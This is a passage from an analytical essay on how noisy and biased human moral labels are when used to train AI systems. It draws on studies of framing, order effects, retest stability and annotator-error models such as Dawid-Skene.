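Inattention is easier to measure than false belief, though the available rates vary with the people and the test. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) asked participants in a moral judgment study who is the smallest if Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max. About 10% got it wrong. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), a study of academics, discarded any answer given in under four seconds, which removed fewer than 1% of the answers from people who could respond at their own pace. Neither check is exact, because some people may find the height question hard even when they concentrate, and a person can spend a minute on a page without reading it.

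Suppose that 10 of 100 labelers answer at random and the other 90 split 80% to 20%. The recorded split will be about 77% to 23%. Only about five labels will differ from what the labelers would have chosen with more care, because about half of the random answers will match by chance. Random answers pull results toward an even split, so inattentive labelers make a group look more divided over values than it is.

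Distraction and haste are milder forms of inattention than not reading at all. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 14,003 participants. Some experimenters had people memorize a pattern of dots while judging. Others tired or stressed them beforehand, hurried them, made them wait, or told them to think carefully. The studies bear on Joshua Greene's theory that careful thought makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

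Rehren reports the results as a standardized difference, which is the gap between two groups' average verdicts divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual verdicts spread. It usually goes by the letter d, and Rehren's version, g, is nearly the same. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To turn d into a number of labels, suppose that people's views form a bell curve and that everyone past a cutoff answers "wrong". If a change in conditions shifts the whole curve by d, and the cutoff lies midway between the old average and the new one, then

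share of labels moved = 2Φ(d/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The pooled effect was 0.06, which would move about 2 labels in 100 and was not statistically significant. Even this may be too high, because small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. A common correction, trim-and-fill, adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical. With 17 added, the estimate became −0.02. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports one of the larger experiments, which also found no significant effect. Participants favored the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas when hurried and in 45.3% when they had to wait, which is the opposite direction from the one Greene's theory predicts.

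Many verdicts could still have changed without showing up in Rehren's average, which measures net movement toward or away from the sacrifice. If distraction pushed some people each way, the changes would cancel. The effect was 0.11, or about 4 labels in 100, in studies whose experimenters had confirmed that their method worked, for instance by checking that hurried people answered faster. Rehren also notes that time pressure may reduce comprehension. A tired labeler who has understood the case will probably give much the same verdict as a fresh one, but a labeler too rushed to understand it may not.

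### Wording

A framing effect is a change of judgment caused by wording that leaves the described facts the same. For example, in 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

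In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options once in positive terms, such as lives saved, and once in negative terms, such as lives lost. They excluded studies whose two versions differed in their facts and studies that asked people about their own medical treatment. The pooled effect was d = 0.50 in experiments that gave each version to a different group, and d = 0.67 in the smaller number that gave both versions to the same people. These two figures are not comparable because they divide by different measures of spread.

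Published studies probably exaggerate the effect of wording. Few small studies with small effects appeared in print, and many results fell along the usual threshold for statistical significance, which would be very unlikely by chance. A trim-and-fill correction added 93 hypothetical results and lowered the estimate to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). The correction assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided pattern, so the true average may lie outside that range, but wording almost certainly has some effect.

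Under the bell-curve assumption, a d of 0.50 means that about 60% of labelers give a certain answer under one wording and 40% under the other, a shift of 20 labels in 100. A d of 0.22 means 54% and 46%, or about 9 in 100. The same d changes fewer labels when people mostly agree. If 90% give an answer under one wording, a d of 0.22 against that answer lowers the share to about 86%. Wording therefore changes the most labels on evenly split items, where it can also reverse the majority label.

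These are averages over very different experiments. Given the spread that McDonald and colleagues estimate, a new experiment could easily find no effect, or one twice the uncorrected average. About 85% of the results also come from the original disease problem or modified versions of it. The original gave an effect of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for everything else. Cases with no human lives at stake gave 0.43, which is not significantly less than life-and-death cases, but there were only 25 such results. Online and in-person studies found almost identical effects, which suggests that wording affects crowdworkers about as much as it affects people in a laboratory.

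The disease problem may also be unusually sensitive to wording. Both programs save 200 people on average, so a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. If the wording sways such a person, neither answer is a mistake, and the label is closer to a non-attitude. Few requests to a chatbot are this evenly balanced, although the borderline ones that researchers tend to collect may be.

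### Order

An order effect is a change of judgment caused by the order in which cases or options appear. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) looked for order effects in professional philosophers, who should be good at resisting them, and in other academics and people outside universities. They presented pairs of moral cases and varied which case came first. One pair contrasted two ways of killing one person to save five. Others contrasted harming someone with failing to help, or the same reckless act with and without a fatal result. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

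In their 2015 study, they tried to eliminate the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read a case called Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. They also read either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, in which someone drops the hiker into its path through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

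| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect of order (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who read first about diverting the boxcar (the Switch case) rated it mildly good on average, while those who had just read about killing someone more directly rated it mildly bad. When Switch came first, 24% of people rated it the same as Push, compared with 45% when it came second.

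Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. The share of professors specializing in ethics who rated the two cases equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that ethicists are more affected by order.

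Philosophers were no less affected by wording than other academics. When the options for handling a disaster mentioned how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options mentioned how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. These gaps are much larger than the pooled estimates of McDonald and colleagues would suggest, which again shows that the effect of wording depends heavily on the case.

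In 2012, philosophers were more likely to endorse the general principle that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect if they had read the cases in the order that made the two kinds of killing look different (62% versus 46%). This result did not hold up in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, with no significant difference. The effect of order on verdicts about particular cases has held up better, and the Daily Nous post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed it.

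An order effect need not be an error. A labeler who judges Switch more harshly after reading Push may have noticed that both acts kill a person who would otherwise have lived. If so, that rating is better informed than one from someone who had not yet read Push. But the first case could equally have left a mood or a number in mind that shifted the second rating toward it. The ratings fit both explanations, and the labeler would want to withdraw the label only if the second were true.

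### A bias that shrank

Wording and order effects have held up better than some other claims about moral bias. For example, many studies reported that people condemn wrongdoing more severely when something unrelated, such as a bad smell in the room, disgusts them. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished results and found a small effect of 0.11, strongest for tastes and smells. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin consider even the estimate an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws.

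The formula for labels moved makes the three pooled results comparable.

| What experimenters changed | Pooled effect | After trim-and-fill or similar correction | Labels moved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording (McDonald and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 20, or 9 corrected |
| Incidental disgust (Landy and Goodwin) | 0.11 | −0.01 | 4, or under 1 corrected |
| Distraction, fatigue, time and instructions (Rehren) | 0.06 | −0.02 | 2, or under 1 corrected |

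For a developer, these findings are mildly reassuring about the conditions in which labelers work, but less so about the text they read. They are also a reason to distrust any single experiment that reports a dramatic new bias, since the early disgust studies looked convincing too.

### Do these effects make moral judgments unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing and order effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He reasons that if a person judges an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one judgment must be incorrect. On his view, a way of forming judgments that often produces such errors is unreliable, so people should not trust it without independent confirmation, and a judgment that needs confirmation is not justified by itself. He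 concludes only that moral beliefs need support from reasoning, not that they are never justified.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, because about 80% of people exposed to framing effects do not change their answers. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that her review missed many studies and misread the numbers. Their own corrected estimate is a shift of 9 labels in 100, but concluding that the other 91 would stay the same would misread the numbers in the same way. Suppose 60% of one group say "wrong" under one wording and 40% of another group say so under a second wording. At least 20% of people would answer differently if they saw the other version, but the true figure could be much higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

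Researchers have to question the same people twice to learn how many switch. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with 9 in 100, because any difference counted as inconsistent and the average gap was only about one point. Some of the inconsistency may be occasion noise, which is change in one person's labels that has no particular cause. The share of verdicts that reverse because of wording alone is probably well below 62%, but it could still be above 9%.

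How much unreliability is acceptable depends partly on the stakes, and McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can settle the question. An error rate that would be harmless in a survey about trolley problems may be unacceptable when moral mistakes break up families or, one might add, when a company trains a widely used system on people's moral judgments.

Another defense of intuitionism is that, although overall verdicts are unstable, people are more consistent about which facts matter. A person might waver over whether to push the hiker but never doubt that the hiker's death counts against it. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested statements about which facts matter and found little or no effect of order or of whether the text described "you" or someone else. Andow thought this shifted the burden of proof onto those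 who call such judgments unreliable, though it did not prove intuitionism.

In one of Andow's experiments, only 72% of participants agreed that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him, which ought to be obvious. Dabbagh suspected that the rest had taken the question to be about whether pushing was wrong overall. When he reran two of the experiments with the question clarified, agreement rose to about 90%, the same share as passed the height question. About 20 people in 100 had apparently disagreed because they misunderstood the question. This effect is as large as the uncorrected framing effect and easier to fix.

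The defense is a reason to ask labelers what counts for and against an answer, as well as whether it is acceptable. Labelers might agree that an answer about overdoses gives useful safety information and makes drug use easier, regardless of how the questions are worded or ordered. But a company training a chatbot needs to know whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and labelers' judgments about that change with order and wording.

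### Which wording gave the right answer?

All of this assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing, which some psychologists doubt. David Mandel has suggested that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain program is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it is reasonable to switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Philosophers familiar with the puzzle presumably knew that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected them as much as it affected other people. The wording also had less effect in the second case people read, although the sentences would have implied "at least" there too.

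Readers know that people choose words for reasons, so a change in wording can change what they believe about a case. If a prompt describes an answer as "tips for avoiding an overdose", a labeler may infer that the user is worried about safety. If it describes the same answer as "tips for using heroin", she may infer that the user is not. Her two labels may both be sensible, because she formed a different belief about the user each time. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* makes a similar point about bias, using a hypothetical survey in which people prefer to save women over men. In a society with far too many men, they might be trying to restore the balance rather than showing prejudice. Someone has to check case by case whether the feature that changed the verdict was irrelevant.

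Even when the difference in wording is irrelevant, the experiment does not show which label is correct. If 54% of people call an answer harmful under one wording and 46% under another, a developer knows that about 8 labels in 100 depend on the wording, but not which wording misled people. There may be no neutral description, since any sentence about the disease has to mention the living, the dead or both. Averaging the two results to 50% is no better justified, because one wording may mislead people more than the other.

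An ordinary labeling project would not reveal the effect of a misleading phrase, because everyone reads the same text. The phrase pushes all the labels in one direction, and the labelers may even agree more closely as a result. To find out which labels were errors by the labelers' own standard, researchers would have to show the same people two wordings of the same case and ask which verdict they want to keep.

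## How often do people contradict their own moral labels?

Showing the same person the same case on another day is a simpler check than rewording the case. If the answer changes, a single label was a poor record of what that person thinks. People who build language data sets seldom do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, reported doing so. Psychologists and ethicists have checked more carefully, and we can use their results to estimate how much of the disagreement between labelers comes from individuals changing their own answers.

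### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several others. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with only the characters' names changed.

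The correlation between the two weeks' ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Test designers often treat 0.70 as adequate, though that is only a convention. A correlation doesn't show how many verdicts changed, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted reversals, meaning ratings that crossed the midpoint of the scale.

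| What the character could do | People who reversed |
|---|---|
| Kill a patient and give the organs to five others | 8% |
| Push a man in front of a runaway railroad car | 10% |
| Smother her own crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 12% |
| Draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one | 16% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | 16% |
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 20% |

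On average, 14% of labels reversed, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most were not small shifts around the middle. Just over half the participants reversed at least once, usually on only one or two dilemmas, so the reversals did not come from a few unreliable people.

Some of these people may have changed their minds because they thought more about the dilemmas. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third week. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People often misjudge why they changed an answer, so these figures are rough.

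Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also report that people who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again, and conclude that the changes did not generally last. This evidence is weaker because it shows that some judgments are more changeable than others, but not what share of the new answers people kept. Even someone who answered by tossing a coin would keep a new answer half the time. Most of the reversals still look like occasion noise, because so few people could give a reason for them.

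Comparisons of AI answers may be less stable than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 59% for comparisons where the first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons were about how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, which is only partly a moral question.

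### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, a task that resembles a comparison label. The larger of their two studies ran for up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six of those choices came up twice per session, so anyone who finished the study made each of them 20 times. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to keep people from recognizing the repeats. They analyzed the 52 people who made at least half of the requested choices.

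Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. Average stability was at least 99% on three easy cases and between 85.8% and 87.9% on three controversial ones. They put the rate of changed answers on controversial cases at about 10% to 18% across both studies, although their averages for single cases range only from 10% to 14%. Some people never changed an answer, while others came close to choosing each patient half the time.

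Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. For one case, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they gave a different one. The changes were probably not misclicks either, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

How close the choice was explains more of the changed answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to calculate a total for each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' totals were closer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn a person's values from labels, because close cases reveal the most about where that person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

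Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that many of the people who contradicted themselves may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake or changing their values. But the patients themselves would not be indifferent, they add, so a developer still needs to know when a person had no preference.

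### How much of the disagreement is noise?

In Boerstler and colleagues' case S2C1, patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one dependent, but has waited two years longer and could work more hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 63.2% of the time. Comparing participants' repeated answers to the case can show how much of this disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves.

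Start with two different people and take one answer from each. They disagree if the first chooses A and the second B, or the other way round, which happens with probability

2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.465

Now take two answers from one person. Someone who gives the usual answer with probability s will contradict himself with probability 2s(1 − s). Putting in the average stability of 0.858 gives 0.244, but this is too high because people differ in how stable they are. Suppose one person always chooses the same patient and another makes the usual choice 71.6% of the time. Their average stability is 85.8%, yet they contradict themselves 0% and 40.7% of the time, which averages to 20.3%. For a whole group, subtracting twice the square of the standard deviation, here 0.141, makes the same adjustment:

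0.244 − 2 × 0.141² = 0.204

The same person asked twice therefore gives different answers about 20.4% of the time, while two different people disagree 46.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 0.44. It would be 1 if everyone had the same 63.2% chance of choosing A, because people would then contradict themselves as often as they contradicted each other, and 0 if nobody ever changed an answer. So occasion noise accounts for roughly 44% of the disagreement on this case, and lasting differences between people account for the other 56%.

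People look slightly more consistent than they are when the number of repeats is limited. Over 20 choices, someone who decided by coin toss would, on average, favor one patient about 59% of the time by luck, rather than 50%. Multiplying the figure for one person by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of repeats, removes this bias. With 20 repeats, 20.4% becomes 21.5%, and the share due to noise rises to 46%. Some participants saw the case only about 10 times. If all participants had, the share would be 49%.

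The other two controversial cases in the study give similar results.

| Case | Split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with self | Share due to noise | Corrected for 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63–37 | 46.5% | 20.4% | 44% | 46% |
| S2C2 | 53–47 | 49.8% | 19.4% | 39% | 41% |
| S2C3 | 72–28 | 40.4% | 17.1% | 42% | 44% |

On the easy cases, nearly all of the disagreement is noise. In one easy case, two people give different labels 1.6% of the time, and one person labeling it twice gives different labels about as often, which is what occasional slips would produce.

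On S2C1, 14% of answers departed from the person's usual choice, but two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time. The 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report is also how often two answers from the same person differed, so it corresponds to the 20% figure, although their scale let people avoid taking a side.

The 44% figure is only an estimate of occasion noise. Some participants may have reconsidered for a good reason, and some may have responded to the shuffled layout, which would be an order effect. But anyone who recognized a case and repeated their earlier answer to seem consistent would have hidden some noise. The participants were a small group of Americans with no stake in who got a kidney.

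Noise of this size limits how well any system can predict a single label. A program that always predicted each person's usual choice on S2C1 would be right only about 86% of the time. Averaging over many labelers reduces the noise, but much of it remains with a panel of two or three. The 56% includes every lasting difference between people, not just differences in values. For example, a person with a false belief about transplants would give the same answer in all ten sessions, and that error would count toward the 56%.

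### Simpler rules or random answers?

Changes in a person's answers may follow a pattern. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for one in a larger version of the kidney study. In this version, 404 people completed three to five sessions, and each patient was described by eight features. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

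For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical rule that predicted the 60 choices from the patients' features. They then measured how much each person's rule and answers changed between sessions. Splitting people at the median on both measures gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
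| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started from a more complicated rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and kept changing their weights |

People with stable answers were simplifying. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later labels better. But they may also have tired of reading eight features and relied on just one or two, in which case the earlier labels are better. People who were unstable in both respects come closest to changing at random. They answered faster than those who kept a stable but complicated rule, which is consistent with carelessness, although Keswani and colleagues allow that they may have been considering each case afresh.

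The group sizes do not show how common random change is, because splitting a sample at the median puts about half of it in the unstable category, however steady its members are. Fitted rules also exaggerate instability. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person still agreed on only 89% of possible choices. Models of the same real person agreed on 80%, and models of two different people agreed on 73%.

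When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also mostly got worse as the number of choices between the training and test data increased. A developer training a model would want to follow a considered change and ignore one caused by fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, usually can't show which kind of change occurred, so developers need to ask people for their reasons.

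### Answers without an opinion behind them

A person who wavers between two patients has some view about what matters, but people also answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. People without a view may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

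Later psychologists described an intermediate condition, in which people form a preference when asked for one. On one account, a person has many thoughts about a topic and answers from whichever come to mind. Suppose a labeler thinks both that an assistant should stay out of politics and that dodging questions is annoying. Her verdict on a neutral answer may depend on which thought came first, though she sincerely holds both. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps, which suggests that people can hold such preferences loosely.

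Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types along these lines. They illustrate the types with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored AI models' answers. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, and they classified each case by hand.

| Type of label | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases |
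|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet firm | An AI's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

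Measurement artifacts are mostly correctable errors, while value disagreements are differences in genuine preferences. Constructed preferences fall in between, because the labeler's considerations are their own but the weight they give each one depends on the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes, fix tasks that cause artifacts, and interpret constructed preferences with caution.

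The 25 non-attitudes have limited relevance to moral labels, because all of them concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues used that label when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, and people plausibly have preferences about moral content, so moral cases were very unlikely to receive it. Someone who has never thought about a moral question and answers at random would therefore probably be classified as constructing a preference. The counts also don't measure how common each type is overall, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent pairs. The rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear too, as they give it as 20% of 683 pairs in one place and 55% of about 44,000 in another.

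### One request in two wordings

No one rated the same prompt twice for PluriHarms, the collection of harm ratings from 0 to 100, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these pairs 16.7% of labelers' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

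Those may not be the same request. Labelers rated the first 15 points higher on average, so as a group they apparently saw a difference, perhaps because raising power sounds like an engineer's goal. In another supposedly equivalent pair, one question was which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other was where its chief executive went to college. Those are different questions, although few people would call either harmful.

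In each of four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt clearly worse, but 7.9% of ratings went the opposite way by more than 15 points. They interpret these reversals as likely non-attitudes. Some are hard to explain otherwise. For example, one labeler gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Other reversals may express a view. One labeler rated a question about objects used for self-injury as more harmful when the writer claimed to want to avoid the risks, perhaps because the labeler suspected a pretext. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree.

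### Are inconsistent labelers more permissive?

The finding that removing inconsistent labelers flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm depends on another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts of the same size. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across a random set.

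Labelers with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Across all labelers, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Labelers with higher ratios, the less consistent ones, were more permissive, so averaging does not cancel out their inconsistency, and removing them makes the pooled verdict stricter. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company could not easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

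But a labeler's ratings within a theme can reasonably vary because the prompts differ. Suppose one labeler rates every privacy prompt about 80, while another gives 10 to a question about what records schools keep and 95 to a request for a particular child's address. The second labeler may appear less consistent and more permissive, though she is only drawing finer distinctions. If many of the removed labelers are like her, the filter removes a value disagreement, and the cleaned data reflect the stricter side's view.

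The number of flipped verdicts is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five labelers. Compared with panels drawn from all labelers, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when panels came from only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from only the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the 18.6% must come from a smaller set of prompts or a different way of counting. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

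### Stable mistakes and reasonable changes

Even a perfect retest would not separate errors from values. The labeler who falsely believes that advice on avoiding overdoses leads more people to take drugs will mark it harmful on every retest. A labeler who misreads the story of the nurse may misread it again, because the phrase that misled him is still there. Labelers who read a word such as "helpful" in different senses can also pass every retest, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so a retest would not reveal that they were answering different questions.

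A changed label is no easier to interpret. Suppose a labeler says the nurse's lie was wrong, spends the next week with a dying relative, and then says it was not wrong. She may have learned how honesty can hurt a family, and she would not consider either label a careless mistake. Another labeler could give the same two answers just because she was tired.

Retests are still cheap enough to use for checking labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary labelers. If a person gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true rate of repeating an answer could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

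## Can the pattern of labels alone show which disagreements are errors?

A retest compares a labeler only with himself, so it misses every error he repeats. Researchers can also compare labelers with one another across many cases and look for people whose answers stand out. This works well for finding carelessness, but it can't distinguish an error shared by a group of labelers from a shared value unless the researcher already assumes something about how people make errors.

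### Estimating truth and error together

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method to estimate how often individual doctors made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that, given this label, labelers err independently of one another. Each labeler has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label.

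Both the true labels and the error tables are unknown, but either would be easy to estimate from the other, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example from the share of votes.
2. Treat the guess as correct and count how often each labeler gives each answer. This fills in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item.
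4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π_k is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that labeler j gives the answer y_j when the true label is k, then

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all possible labels turns the results into probabilities.

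In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give a small example in which the model overrules the majority. To put it in terms of harm, suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are truly harmful and three labelers judge one answer.

| Labeler | Marks truly harmful answers "harmful" | Marks truly harmless answers "harmful" | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
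| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The formula gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "harmful" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "harmless". The probability that the answer is harmful is only about 11%, although two of the three labelers marked it harmful. A and B raise so many false alarms that their votes together count for less than C's. The model also gives no weight to labelers whose mix of answers is the same whatever the truth is, which makes it useful when some people click at random.

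Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of words in sentences. A dictionary supplied the possible answers, so it was reasonable to assume that one of them was usually right. That assumption is much harder to justify for moral labels. An error table has an entry for calling a wrong act acceptable but none for holding different values, so the model counts every label that differs from the inferred truth as an error. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to allow for items that are harder to judge or easier to guess, but it still infers a single consensus label for each item.

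### Seventy labelers against thirty

Suppose 100 labelers judge 60 acts as "wrong" or "acceptable". They all call 20 acts of cruelty wrong and 20 harmless favors acceptable. The other 20 acts are lies told out of kindness. Seventy of the labelers call all 20 lies wrong, and the other 30 call them all acceptable.

Independent slips can't explain this pattern. If each labeler had a 30% chance of answering "acceptable" to each kind lie, fewer than one in a thousand would give the same answer all 20 times, but all 100 did.

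The Dawid-Skene method starts from the vote shares, so it initially gives each kind lie a 70% chance of being wrong. The table shows the error rates it then estimates for the two groups.

| Labelers | Stage | Wrong acts they call "acceptable" | Acceptable acts they call "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 | First round | 0% | 23% |
| The 30 | First round | 41% | 0% |
| The 70 | Final | 0% | 0% |
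| The 30 | Final | 50% | 0% |

With the first-round tables, the odds that a kind lie is wrong rise from 7:3 to more than 10³⁰:1. They rise this much because the model counts the 70 votes as independent evidence. If the 70 labelers all learned the same rule about lying as children, their votes are closer to a single piece of evidence. The final tables give the other 30 labelers a 50% chance of missing a wrong act. If 70 people had accepted kind lies and 30 had condemned them, the model would have attributed the errors to those 30 instead.

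The model's preference for the majority also depends on where the calculation starts. If the two true labels are swapped throughout, so that cruelty is acceptable and favors are wrong, and the rows of every error table are swapped to match, the model fits people's labels exactly as well as before. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, rule out such swapped solutions by adding an assumption, for example that people are more likely to pick the true label than any particular false one. This assumption is reasonable for doctors and probably for judgments of cruelty, but applied to kind lies alone, it would assume the answer to the disputed question.

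Even if everyone agreed to treat the majority's verdict as the standard, the labels would not show why the 30 depart from it. Perhaps they share a bias. They would condemn kind lies if they knew how often such lies end up hurting people, but they all falsely believe that this hardly ever happens. Or perhaps they share a value. They know how often people get hurt, and they still think that kindness matters more than honesty. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations:

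P(bias | labels) / P(value | labels) = [P(bias) / P(value)] × [P(labels | bias) / P(labels | value)]

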